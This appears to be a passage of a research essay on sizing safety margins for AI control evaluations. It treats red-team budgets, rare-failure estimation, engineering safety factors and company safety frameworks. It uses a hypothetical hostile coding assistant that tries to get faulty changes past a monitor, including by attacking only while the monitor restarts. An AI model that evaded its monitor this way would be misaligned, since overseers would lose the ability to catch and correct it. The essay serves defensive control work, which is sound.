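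But the condition without feedback withheld only the verdict, so on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, models could still run code and see what it did. The coding assistant can run its faulty change too, but it normally can't run the monitor. Its position is closer to Humanity's Last Exam, where models had no tools and had to judge their own answers. On that benchmark, the chance to submit again added 25 points with feedback and 9 without.

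The scoring was also generous, because a run succeeded if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model later submitted a different answer. The assistant, by contrast, has to decide which change to submit, and an engineer may investigate the ones that fail. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, but their findings about long and short attempts didn't change.

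If extra tokens help less against a monitor than in these tests, the company's risk depends on what it wants those tokens to represent. If they represent a later increase in the assistant's own budget, the increase will help the assistant less too, so a red team that already had as many tokens still covers it. If they represent a better scaffold or a stronger model, the company may have overestimated its margin. Using 6.5 times as many tokens adds 1.75 doublings on cyber tasks but might add only half a doubling against a monitor, while a new scaffold could still deliver its full gain.

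Feedback from the monitor would make the red team's tokens more useful, because the red team could check its drafts before submitting one. The company could then run the red team against the real safeguards at different budgets, such as one, three, ten and thirty times the assistant's. If success keeps rising, the company can measure how it changes with budget on the task it cares about, and doesn't need to rely on a rate from cyber tasks. If the red team fails at every budget, the company still can't estimate a rate for its own task.

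## How many extra samples are needed

The number of extra samples a red team needs depends on whether it is estimating a rate or searching for the best attack. To estimate a rate, it repeats the same kind of attack and counts how often the safeguards miss it, so every failed attempt affects the estimate. In a search, it tries many different attacks and keeps the best, so one success is enough and the failures cost only money.

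### Three divided by the number of runs

Suppose the red team makes n independent attempts and the safeguards stop all of them. If each attempt has a chance p of getting through, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

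p ≈ 3/n

The statistical rule of three puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 1% after 300 clean runs. If the coding assistant makes 10,000 attempts during deployment, a 1% rate would mean 100 faulty changes in the live software. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 runs are too few to show that.

To limit the expected number of failures to 0.1, the company must show that p is at most 1 in 100,000, which takes 300,000 clean runs. That is 30 times the number of attempts in the deployment, and the ratio is the same for a deployment of any size. A single failure during the test raises the upper bound on p to about 4.7/n, so the company then needs about 470,000 runs.

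AISI's longest cyber runs cost about $10 each, so 300,000 runs at that price would cost about $3 million. The engineer's time is a bigger obstacle. If the engineer spends ten minutes on each flagged change, reviewing 300,000 of them would take 50,000 hours, far longer than the three-month window. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with showing that a model is 99.999% reliable, which is also a failure rate of 1 in 100,000.

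As with retries, the runs have to be independent. Ten attempts on each of 30 projects may amount to only 30 independent tests, which would put the bound closer to 10%. If the company would switch the assistant off after catching it, far fewer than 10,000 attempts matter.

Extra help for the red team can reduce the number of runs needed. If the company could show that the help makes each attempt at least 100 times as likely to succeed, 3,000 clean runs would be enough to bound the assistant's own rate at 1 in 100,000. But the company couldn't then count the same help towards later gains.

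### Forecasting the worst of 90,000 queries

A record of passes and failures doesn't distinguish a near miss from a hopeless attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by measuring a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. For the coding assistant, the query would be a task, and the probability would be the chance that an attack on that task gets past the safeguards.

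Small but non-zero probabilities of complying with a harmful request seem to be common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. One model complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

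Jones and colleagues want to know how high the elicitation probability will be for the riskiest query in a large deployment. They define Q(n), the top 1/n quantile, as the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds:

P[p(x) ≥ Q(n)] = 1/n

Q(90,000) is therefore roughly the highest probability to expect among 90,000 queries. They forecast it from a much smaller test set as follows:

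1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where S = 1/n. The score there is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and converting it back gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. The maximum of many samples often follows a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is close to a straight line on this scale, so Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method. They give reasons to expect a Gumbel shape, but two other shapes are also possible under the theory.

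On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the probability by the same proportion. Suppose a company tests 900 tasks, and the elicitation probability on the line is 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest of 90 tasks and 10⁻³ for the riskiest of 900. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, so it would shrink to 2.25 at 9,000 tasks and about 1.69 at 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest of 90,000 tasks is therefore 10^−1.69, or about 2%, compared with about 0.1% for the riskiest task in the test.

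To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries seeking harmful information on each of 19 topics. They made forecasts for four models from test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, and compared them with the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. Across all sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were underestimates. A simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores, underestimated 72% of the time.

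The method is usually roughly right, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of more than a thousand.

### A margin from past errors

A company that has made such forecasts before can use their errors to set a margin. For each past forecast, it calculates

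error = log₁₀(actual probability / forecast probability)

which is positive when the forecast was too low. It then decides how often it can tolerate an underestimate, such as 5% of the time, and finds the error that only 5% of past forecasts exceeded. If that error is 1.2, it multiplies the new forecast by 10^1.2, or about 16. As with the gains of earlier models, the company needs at least 19 past cases before the largest error can serve as a 5% limit.

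The results from Jones and colleagues give a rough idea of how large the adjustment should be. An unadjusted forecast has about a 34% chance of being too low. At most 14% of the misuse forecasts from 900 to 90,000 queries were too low by more than a factor of ten, so multiplying by ten would reduce the chance of an underestimate to 14% or less. In the example above, the forecast of 2% would become 20%. Reducing the chance to 5% might take a much larger factor, because the worst underestimates are so large. The adjusted forecast could then reach 100% and be useless.

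This kind of margin covers only e, the sampling error. It raises the estimated success rate of the attacker the company tested, but it doesn't make that attacker any better, so the company still needs to cover s and g(T) in some other way.

Correcting a forecast afterwards may also help less than fine-tuning the model to make the forecast more accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the Gumbel-tail method on a model instructed never to reveal a password. Correcting the forecasts reduced their squared error by a factor of less than 6, while fine-tuning the model reduced it by a factor of about 60.

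### Making rare failures common

The forecast in the example starts from elicitation probabilities as low as 10⁻⁴, which the company would have to measure. Jones and colleagues could mostly avoid sampling because they looked at the probability of one fixed sentence, which a model can calculate in a single pass. An attack on a monitor takes many steps and can succeed in many forms, so the company would have to sample. Measuring a probability of 10⁻⁴ would take tens of thousands of runs for one task and millions for 900 tasks, which is more than the 300,000 runs the forecast was supposed to replace.

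Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 100 to 500 sampled answers per query, and the forecasts were still accurate. The method therefore seems practical if the riskiest test tasks have failure probabilities of a percent or more. For rarer failures, the company needs a way to measure them with fewer samples.

One option is importance sampling. The evaluator alters the model so that it fails more often, samples from the altered model, and gives each failure a weight:

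weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

If the altered model is 50 times as likely as the original to produce a particular failure, that failure gets a weight of 1/50. Adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by the number of samples estimates the original model's failure rate. Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ with 500 samples.

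The experiments in Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, are closer to the coding assistant. They fine-tuned a small model to avoid a particular security mistake in code. In a test of 2,000 runs, usually neither the original nor the fine-tuned model made the mistake, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had. Their method reverses the effect of the training until the mistake is common, measures how often it occurs, and extrapolates back to the fine-tuned model. With about 1,000 runs to label for each estimate, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

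*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates probabilities as low as one in a billion. Its method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for the rarest events in its simplest tests. The work is motivated by the risk from autonomous agents, but the tests used two small language models and events that could be verified, such as whether a certain word appears. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and spends more of the sampling budget on partial answers that look likely to end in failure.

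All the methods that alter the model can miss a failure that takes more than one form. In a comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a reader gives the example of a model that sometimes insults people, using either of two words. If the altered model uses only one of the words more often, the evaluator will extrapolate from that word and miss the other. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. In a control evaluation, altering the model might make clumsy attacks much more common but leave a well-disguised one as rare as before.

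These methods also need the model's token probabilities, which a developer has but a customer may not. They estimate how much a model's behaviour varies on one fixed input, but Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A good estimate for one task may therefore be of little use for the next.

### A system that waits for an opportunity

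The rule of three and the Gumbel-tail forecast both assume that the test queries and the deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the distributions differ. They hope that past use will often resemble future use, but acknowledge that hostile users may adapt.

Even a random sample can mislead if it is too small to include a rare kind of input. Schwarzer and Niekum show that noise usually makes the forecast too high, but a missing kind of high-risk input makes it too low. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they divided the prompts at random and used 250 to forecast the worst of 2,050 others. The forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

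A hostile assistant makes this worse because it can choose when to attack. Suppose the monitor restarts during one task in 20,000 and checks nothing while restarting. Suppose also that the assistant can tell when this happens, attacks only then, and behaves perfectly on every other task. A random test of 900 tasks has a 96% chance of missing every restart, while a deployment of 10,000 tasks has a 39% chance of including at least one.

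If the red team attacks on randomly chosen tasks, it measures the average strength of the safeguards, but the assistant may attack only when they are weakest. Q(n) is a better guide to this risk than the average because it describes the best opportunity for attack among n tasks. But a forecast of Q(n) won't help either if nothing in the test set resembles a restart of the monitor. More samples would eventually include a restart if the test drew on real tasks, but not if the test environment never restarts the monitor.

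A search can find the restart without waiting for it. The red team can read the system's design and its maintenance logs, look for moments when the monitor is weak, and recreate them. Suppose it makes 50 attempts during simulated restarts and 60% succeed. The logs show how often restarts happen, so over 10,000 tasks the assistant's chance of at least one success is about

1 − e^(−10,000 × 0.6 / 20,000) ≈ 26%

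With 50 runs and some reading, the company has found a risk that 900 random tasks would probably have missed.

The search also assumes that the red team will think of the opportunities the assistant would use. Jones and colleagues warn that a search may look in the wrong place or stop at a poor solution. It may also find failures too rare to occur in practice, and as Yang and colleagues point out, finding a failure doesn't show how often it happens. In the restart example, the company could calculate the risk only because it had logs. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there may be too many possible inputs to search thoroughly, and calls for ways to estimate the risk without first finding a bad input.

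When a search finds nothing, the rule of three gives less reassurance than it seems to, because it only covers the method that was tried. If 300 attempts at a task with one method all fail, that method probably succeeds less than 1% of the time on that task, but a different method could succeed more often.

### Repeated attempts at open mathematics problems

A recent mathematics test shows what extra attempts can and can't find. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 conjectures that were posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős and were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof. In the official run, each model got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none.

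Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. They report that it solved 5 of the 68 across all attempts.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cheapest solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about 11 times the roughly $20,000 spent on the official run, and produced two and a half times as many solutions. Longer attempts may have helped more than extra ones. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so repeating the official run with the same limit might have found none of them.

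An average success rate would hide most of this pattern. The model solved two of the problems every time, three of them some of the time, and the other 56 never. Given 172 failures on those 56 problems, the average success rate on them is probably below about 2%, but each problem had only two to five attempts. After three failures on one problem, the 95% upper bound on the model's chance of solving it is still 63% (using 1 − 0.05^(1/3), since the rule of three doesn't work for so few attempts). A red team that tries each of 56 possible weaknesses three times without success likewise has good evidence that most of them are hard to exploit, but very little evidence about any one of them.

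The failures also did not show that the problems were out of reach. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. GPT-6 Astra had repeatedly failed to solve 56 of the 68, so at least five of the 17 must be problems it had failed on.

An older result also suggests that running different models can solve problems that repeated runs of one model miss. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 on an earlier set of maths problems gave steadily smaller gains, and the share of problems solved at least once seemed to level off below 50%. Adding existing runs of other models raised that share to 57%. A red team with money for more samples should therefore spend some of it on different attack models, scaffolds and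 starting ideas, and record the results for each weakness separately.

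## Choosing the size of the margin and checking it

A company that knows roughly how much extra tokens and better methods help the red team still has to decide how far ahead of its assistant the red team must be. It could use the same multiple every time, or forecast the gains during the deployment window and set the margin to match. It could also keep its current red team and retest sooner when gains speed up.

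### Three ways to set the margin

Under a fixed multiple, the red team might always have to perform at four times the assistant's measured time horizon, which is two doublings ahead. The company can announce the rule years in advance, outsiders can check whether it has complied, and managers will find it hard to argue the number down in the week before a release. But four times may be far too much for an assistant on a locked-down server and far too little for one that customers can modify. The rule also doesn't change when methods start to improve faster. And if poor elicitation has hidden that the assistant's real horizon is already four times the measured one, the red team has no lead.

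A forecast fits the deployment better. The company looks at how much earlier models gained over windows of the same length, and chooses a margin that such gains would exceed only rarely, perhaps 5% of the time. The margin then grows with the window, and people can later check whether the forecast was right. But hardly anyone has the data to make such a forecast. Anthropic's original safety policy, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer to allow for scaling up a model. In a review a year later, recorded in the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. It relied on observations and rough predictions instead, and judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly, but added that it might need quantitative predictions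 later. Another problem with forecasting is that a company that wants to deploy a model has a reason to predict small gains.

A re-evaluation rule keeps the margin fixed and changes the window. Since the margin has to cover the present gap, later gains and sampling error, the longest safe window is

T = (m − s − e) / v

where v is the rate of gain in doublings per month. In the running example, m is 1.75, s is 1, e is 0.25 and v is one sixth, so T is three months. If gains start arriving twice as fast, T falls to six weeks. The company doesn't have to predict a year ahead, only to notice changes in v soon enough. However, gains may come in jumps, and one large jump could use up the margin before anyone has measured a faster rate. The rule is also no help with a large present gap. If s were really 1.5, T would be zero, and no window would be short enough.

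Testing takes time too. If an evaluation takes a month and the window is six weeks, the company has to start the next evaluation two weeks after finishing the last, and the work may suffer. Anthropic once finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and reported that the delay had improved their quality. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. A rule that shortens the window as progress speeds up would make rushing more likely, and a rushed measurement would increase s when the company had the least margin to spare.

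All three methods can also produce a margin that is too large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitor must send 5% of the assistant's changes to an engineer to stop a red team two doublings ahead, and 40% to stop one four doublings ahead. With 10,000 changes and ten minutes per review, the larger margin raises the engineers' work from about 83 hours to 667, and the assistant may no longer be worth using. Engineers who see mostly false alarms may also read each change less carefully, which would make the real safeguards weaker than the ones the red team tested. A company whose useful products keep failing the test will also be tempted to choose a weaker red team.

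The company's best choice is probably to forecast the gains, add a fixed multiple for errors in the forecast, and agree in advance on what would trigger an early re-evaluation. Engineers have long argued about how far a forecast can replace a fixed multiple.

### What a safety factor covers in engineering

In the 1860s, a German railway engineer recommended making parts under tension twice as strong as their expected load required. A safety factor like this is usually the largest load a structure can carry without failing in a particular way, divided by the load it actually carries. For the coding assistant, the equivalent is the ability of the strongest red team that the safeguards stopped, divided by the assistant's ability.

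According to Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, standard accounts of structural mechanics give five sources of failure that safety factors are meant to compensate for. Each has a counterpart in a control evaluation:

1. Loads may be higher than anyone foresaw. The assistant might get a better scaffold or a larger token budget than the company expected.
2. Materials may be worse than foreseen. The monitor might miss more attacks than it did in the test, or the engineer might get tired.
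3. The theory of how the structure fails may be imperfect. The company might wrongly believe that extra tokens for the red team can stand in for a new scaffold.
4. The structure may fail in a way that nobody knew about. The assistant might find a kind of attack that no red team has tried.
5. People make mistakes, for example in the design. An evaluator might count a successful attack as a failure.

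A single margin can cover several errors at once. Suppose a bridge has a safety factor of 2, but the engineer's theory overestimated its strength by 40%. The bridge can then carry only 1.43 times the expected load (2/1.4). If traffic is also 30% heavier than expected, the safety factor falls to 1.1 (1.43/1.3). The bridge still holds, but it has almost no margin left for a weak batch of steel.

An engineer could calculate the probability of failure directly instead of using a safety factor. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, compared the two approaches and concluded that they complement each other. Probabilistic assessment helps engineers set priorities and see how much each safety measure achieves. But most applications involve too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure, and safety factors are still needed for dangers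 that can't be assigned a meaningful probability.

Hansson's earlier paper explains why. Engineers can often describe variation in loads and materials with a probability distribution, though they may have too little data to know its shape at the extremes, where failures happen. Imperfect theories, unknown failure mechanisms and human errors are harder to account for, because a calculation can't easily correct for the possibility that it is wrong. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who has a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship and an analysis showing that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion per life saved. A good engineer would still include lifeboats, because the analysis might be wrong.

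A forecast can be wrong in ways its confidence level doesn't cover, which is a reason to add a fixed multiple to it. If a company forecasts with 95% confidence that gains in time horizon will stay below one doubling, that figure accounts for the kind of variation seen in earlier models, but not for the chance that time horizon was the wrong thing to measure.

Engineers can also apply separate factors to the load and to the strength. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* gives a simplified version of such a rule, in which the load S and the resistance R each have their own factor:

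S × γ_S ≤ R / γ_R

In a control evaluation, S would be the assistant's measured ability and R the red team's. In the running example, γ_S is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, and covers the present gap and later gains. γ_R is 2^0.25, or about 1.2, and covers the possibility that luck made the red team look better than it is. If the assistant is at two hours, the red team needs about 6.7 hours, as before. Separating the factors makes it harder to use one reserve for two purposes. Building rules may also raise the factors when more people will be in or around a structure, and a company could ask for a larger margin where a successful attack would do more harm.

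### When the load is an adversary

The values of engineering safety factors don't carry over to AI control. A small safety factor usually requires a lot of knowledge. *The science underlying frugal innovations should not be frugal* gives typical factors of 1.3 to 1.5 for aircraft, where extra weight increases fuel use, and says that factors this low need rigorous design procedures. Early studies of ordinary components found factors of 4 to 40, which *Material efficiency at the component level* attributes partly to designers' uncertainty about their task. More precise arithmetic has not removed the need for a margin. *A history of the safety factors* (2011) remarks that engineers calculate loads and stresses to within 0.01% and then add 50 to 100%.

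Toxicology may be a closer comparison, because it also uses tests on one kind of subject to draw conclusions about another. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* describes how regulators start from a dose that did no observed harm in animals and divide it by 100. People now usually explain the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans times a factor of 10 for differences among humans. For substances that may have severe effects, the factor can be as high as 5,000. The two tens are round numbers, and nobody knows exactly how much a given factor reduces risk, because that depends on how harm changes with dose when doses are very low. A company faces a similar problem when it asks how much each doubling of ability raises the chance of getting past its monitor.

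An adversary makes the comparison even weaker. A hostile assistant could look for the safeguard that the company tested least, whereas wind doesn't get stronger where an engineer has made a mistake. Doubling the strength of every other safeguard may then not change the assistant's chances of success. Hansson notes that it is unsettled whether safe design includes protection against criminals and terrorists, and that people have not traditionally held bridge designers responsible for crimes committed on their bridges. Safety factors chosen for weather and traffic therefore offer little guidance about an adversary that can plan.

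The lack of a long failure record also matters, although engineers have less feedback than one might expect. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* points out that most structures never collapse, so people generally don't know how much reserve strength those structures really have. Similarly, a year without an incident gives the company little information about its margin, because the assistant may not have been hostile.

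Several engineering practices carry over. Engineers use different safety factors for different ways of failing, such as fatigue and permanent bending, and a company could set one margin for attacks that need long planning and another for attacks that need many tries. Engineers also build several independent barriers, so that misjudging one doesn't cause the whole system to fail. Hansson also warns that people may use up a safety reserve themselves. Some drivers drive faster when they have better brakes, and an engineer who has heard that the safeguards passed with a large margin may start to skim the flagged changes.

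Human error is harder to cover with a margin than the standard list suggests. Human factors in design and errors in use cause about 90% of structural failures, according to *Safe-by-Design in Engineering*, yet European safety calculations leave them out. Thorburn and MacArthur argue that too much emphasis on partial safety factors disguises the real risk to the public, which comes mostly from gross errors in design or construction. A safety factor can compensate for a slightly wrong calculation but not for a missing beam, and in AI control no margin can compensate for a monitor that the company forgot to connect.

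### METR's protocol from 2024

In 2024, METR published an example protocol meant to turn measurements of AI agents into decisions about safety. METR intended a small team to be able to complete it in about a month with a few million dollars. METR wanted a continuous score because a company can forecast it and use it to describe a safety buffer, which is difficult with a pass or fail result.

The protocol sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a skilled person. Level 0 covers 1 to 4 minutes, and each level's tasks take four times as long as the last, up to 256 hours at level 6. Evaluators average the success rates within each level and add the averages to get a total, L. They then convert it to hours:

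H = 4^L / 60

METR gives the example of an agent that succeeds on all tasks at level 0, then on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four levels, and on none above that. These success rates add up to 3.34, so H is about 1.7 hours. One level equals two doublings, so the running example's margin of 1.75 doublings would be about 0.9 levels.

An agent with a higher score can still be worse at long tasks, which matters for a margin. Another agent in METR's examples scores 8.2 hours but fails every task that takes a person more than 16 hours. A third scores 2.8 hours but completes 30% of tasks that take 16 to 64 hours, because its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. If a red team performed like the 8.2-hour agent and the assistant like the 2.8-hour one, the company could report a margin of about 1.5 doublings, even though the assistant would be better at any attack that took a week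 of work.

The protocol uses confidence intervals to account for sampling error. If a safety case requires 95% confidence that a model is below some threshold, and the 95% interval includes the threshold, evaluators can either treat the model as above it or rerun all the tasks until the interval no longer includes it. If they rerun the tasks, they must correct for checking the interval more than once, since each extra check gives a dangerous model another chance to pass by luck.

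METR then asks evaluators to estimate how much the score would rise if the developer scaled up the model, or if people spent a given number of months on elicitation, and to compare the adjusted score with the threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on the decision. For example, releasing a model's weights requires an allowance for anything people might do by fine-tuning it. METR had only rough numbers for this step. It said its own elicitation study provided a basis for "very approximate estimates" of later performance, and it had not tested whether its score rises smoothly with more compute or elicitation.

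METR also didn't have a full set of thresholds that it felt able to defend, so it offered one "very conservative" bound instead. If a model scored below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that keeping, using or releasing the model, or building a version with up to four times the effective compute, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophic harm. Like a safety factor, this bound used a cautious round number in place of a forecast.

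The bound is now mainly of historical interest. AISI's estimate for the best recent models was already about two hours, even with a stricter success rate and a modest token budget, though AISI used cyber tasks and a different calculation. The bound also concerned what a model could do without safeguards, so it would support an inability argument rather than a control argument.

METR expected that a model would eventually cross the line, and recommended pausing at that point to build better tests before spending heavily on protection. It also recognized that a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to give the result it wanted. A company that recalculated its margin after its safeguards had failed could do the same.

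### Safety buffers in company frameworks

Google has something like a re-evaluation rule. Version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, allows the company to test models more often or change its alert thresholds if the rate of progress suggests that the safety buffer has become too small. The rule doesn't require Google to act, and it doesn't specify the size of the buffer or the rate of progress that would make it inadequate. Version 2.0, published 14 months earlier, has almost the same wording. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, considers the update an improvement but concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

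Part of Google's reasoning could help other companies estimate the present gap. Google usually assumes that others may try harder than its evaluators, but it makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into that field than it does. It may therefore use its own experience of speeding up research with AI as evidence. A company that uses its coding assistant every day is in a similar position for programming, but not for deceiving a monitor, because nobody there is trying to get the assistant to do that.

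The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moves away from predefined safety levels and bases its recommendations for the industry on strong arguments for safety. The company explains that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Without a fixed number, developers can choose a margin that fits each deployment, but they can also choose a weak one. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly about what counts as a good assessment.

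The same policy contains a goal that outsiders could check more easily. Anthropic wants its internal red team to become better at finding possible ways around its misuse safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes together, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Meeting that goal would show a measured lead over a real group of attackers, although those attackers are people and not a hostile model.

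OpenAI's position is less settled. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* adds risk tiers for four areas, including loss of control. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might meet the Preparedness Framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. By then, OpenAI's models had also been involved in a security incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

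A company that sets its margin too high would face delays and extra computing costs for no benefit. The announcement gives some idea of their size, though it concerns safeguards and delays in general. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI has also made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that this monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost.

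*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) is the broadest comparison of such policies. It scored 12 companies on 65 criteria and recommended that thresholds include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. A company that hasn't decided whether it can accept a 5% chance of losing its lead, or only a 0.1% chance, has no way to choose between a small margin and a large one.

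Vague wording may also protect a company. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A regulator could show that a company had broken a promise to keep its red team two doublings ahead, but would find it much harder to show that a buffer wasn't "adequate".

### An illustration with three factors

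Suppose a company wants its margin to cover everything that might happen to an assistant over a year. The assistant's real time horizon is already 1.3 times what evaluators measured, and better methods will multiply it by 1.5. Engineers may also raise the token budget twentyfold, which multiplied the time horizon by about 7 in AISI's cyber tests. The numbers for the present gap and for methods are invented, and the one for compute may not hold for attacks on a monitor. Multiplied together, they give

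1.3 × 1.5 × 7 ≈ 13.7

or about 3.8 doublings. If evaluators measured the assistant at two hours, the red team would have to perform like a system with a time horizon of 27 hours.

Three-quarters of those doublings come from the token budget. If the company fixes the budget so that neither the engineers nor the assistant can change it, the multiple falls to about 2, and the red team needs only about four hours. A firm token limit would help this company more than any improvement in forecasting.

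Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent, but they may overlap. Evaluators may have missed some of the assistant's ability because they stopped its runs too early, and the larger budget would fix that anyway. Better methods may work partly by saving tokens, which matters less when tokens are plentiful. If the larger budget accounts for the whole present gap and half of the method gain (counted in doublings), the calculation becomes

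√1.5 × 7 ≈ 8.6

The factors can also reinforce each other. With a new scaffold, each doubling of the budget might add 0.75 of a doubling to the horizon instead of 0.65. A twentyfold budget would then multiply the horizon by about 9.5 instead of 7, and the total would be above 18. The company can't tell from separate measurements which of these will happen, so it has to measure the assistant with the new methods and the larger budget together.

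Uncertainty then widens the range. Suppose the company is 90% sure that the present gap is within a factor of 1.2 of its estimate in either direction, and that each of the other two gains is within a factor of 1.4. In doublings, these are errors of about 0.26, 0.49 and 0.49. If they are independent, the combined error is

√(0.26² + 0.49² + 0.49²) ≈ 0.74

doublings, or a factor of about 1.7. The 90% range without overlap then runs from about 8 to 23. If the errors are equally likely in either direction, a margin of 13.7 would be too small half the time, while a margin of 23 would be too small about 5% of the time. If the errors all have the same cause, such as a new method that makes everything else work better, the upper end would be about 32.

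| Assumption | Multiple | Doublings | Time horizon the red team needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed token budget | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4 hours |
| Overlapping factors | 8.6 | 3.1 | 17 hours |
| Independent factors | 13.7 | 3.8 | 27 hours |
| Overlapping factors, upper end of range | 14 | 3.8 | 29 hours |
| Independent factors, upper end of range | 23 | 4.5 | 46 hours |

The simple product happens to be close to the cautious figure for overlapping factors because the errors from ignoring the overlap and the uncertainty nearly cancel out, though they might not with other numbers.

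To get the whole 13.7 from extra tokens, the company would need to give the red team about 56 times the assistant's budget, assuming AISI's average rate. AISI estimated that rate over only a twentyfold increase, so the gains might level off before the red team reached that budget.

### Evidence that could correct the number

Once the assistant is in use, the company can start replacing its guesses with evidence. The table lists four sources, from most to least useful for setting the size of a margin.

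| Evidence | What it measures | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-model re-tests | The present gap and later gains, in doublings | Too low if the team is less inventive than outsiders, or if new models gain more than old ones |
| Changes in customers' scaffolds and budgets | How quickly better methods and more compute reach real use | Too low if customers keep good scaffolds private; too high if they spend extra tokens on bigger jobs |
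| Problems found after release that the red team missed | How much of what attackers can do the red team failed to find | Too low if few people look; too high if people mostly report trivial flaws |
| Incident reports | Whether something happened that the evaluation had seemed to rule out | Too low, because companies miss some incidents and keep others quiet |

Frozen-model re-tests, which repeat an old evaluation on saved weights with newer methods, come first because their results are in the same unit as the margin and they don't require anything to go wrong in deployment. Testing an old model against its old safeguards until they fail shows how much reserve the safeguards had, which a year of ordinary use would not reveal.

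Records of scaffolds and budgets measure causes of improvement, so the company has to estimate the change in ability from them. If the typical budget per task has quadrupled, and each doubling of the budget adds 0.65 doublings to the time horizon, the company can estimate that the time horizon has grown by 1.3 doublings. That estimate is rough, but the company can update it every day, which makes these records the best trigger for an early re-evaluation. A company that uses the assistant only internally can keep the same records of its own engineers' changes to scaffolds and budgets.

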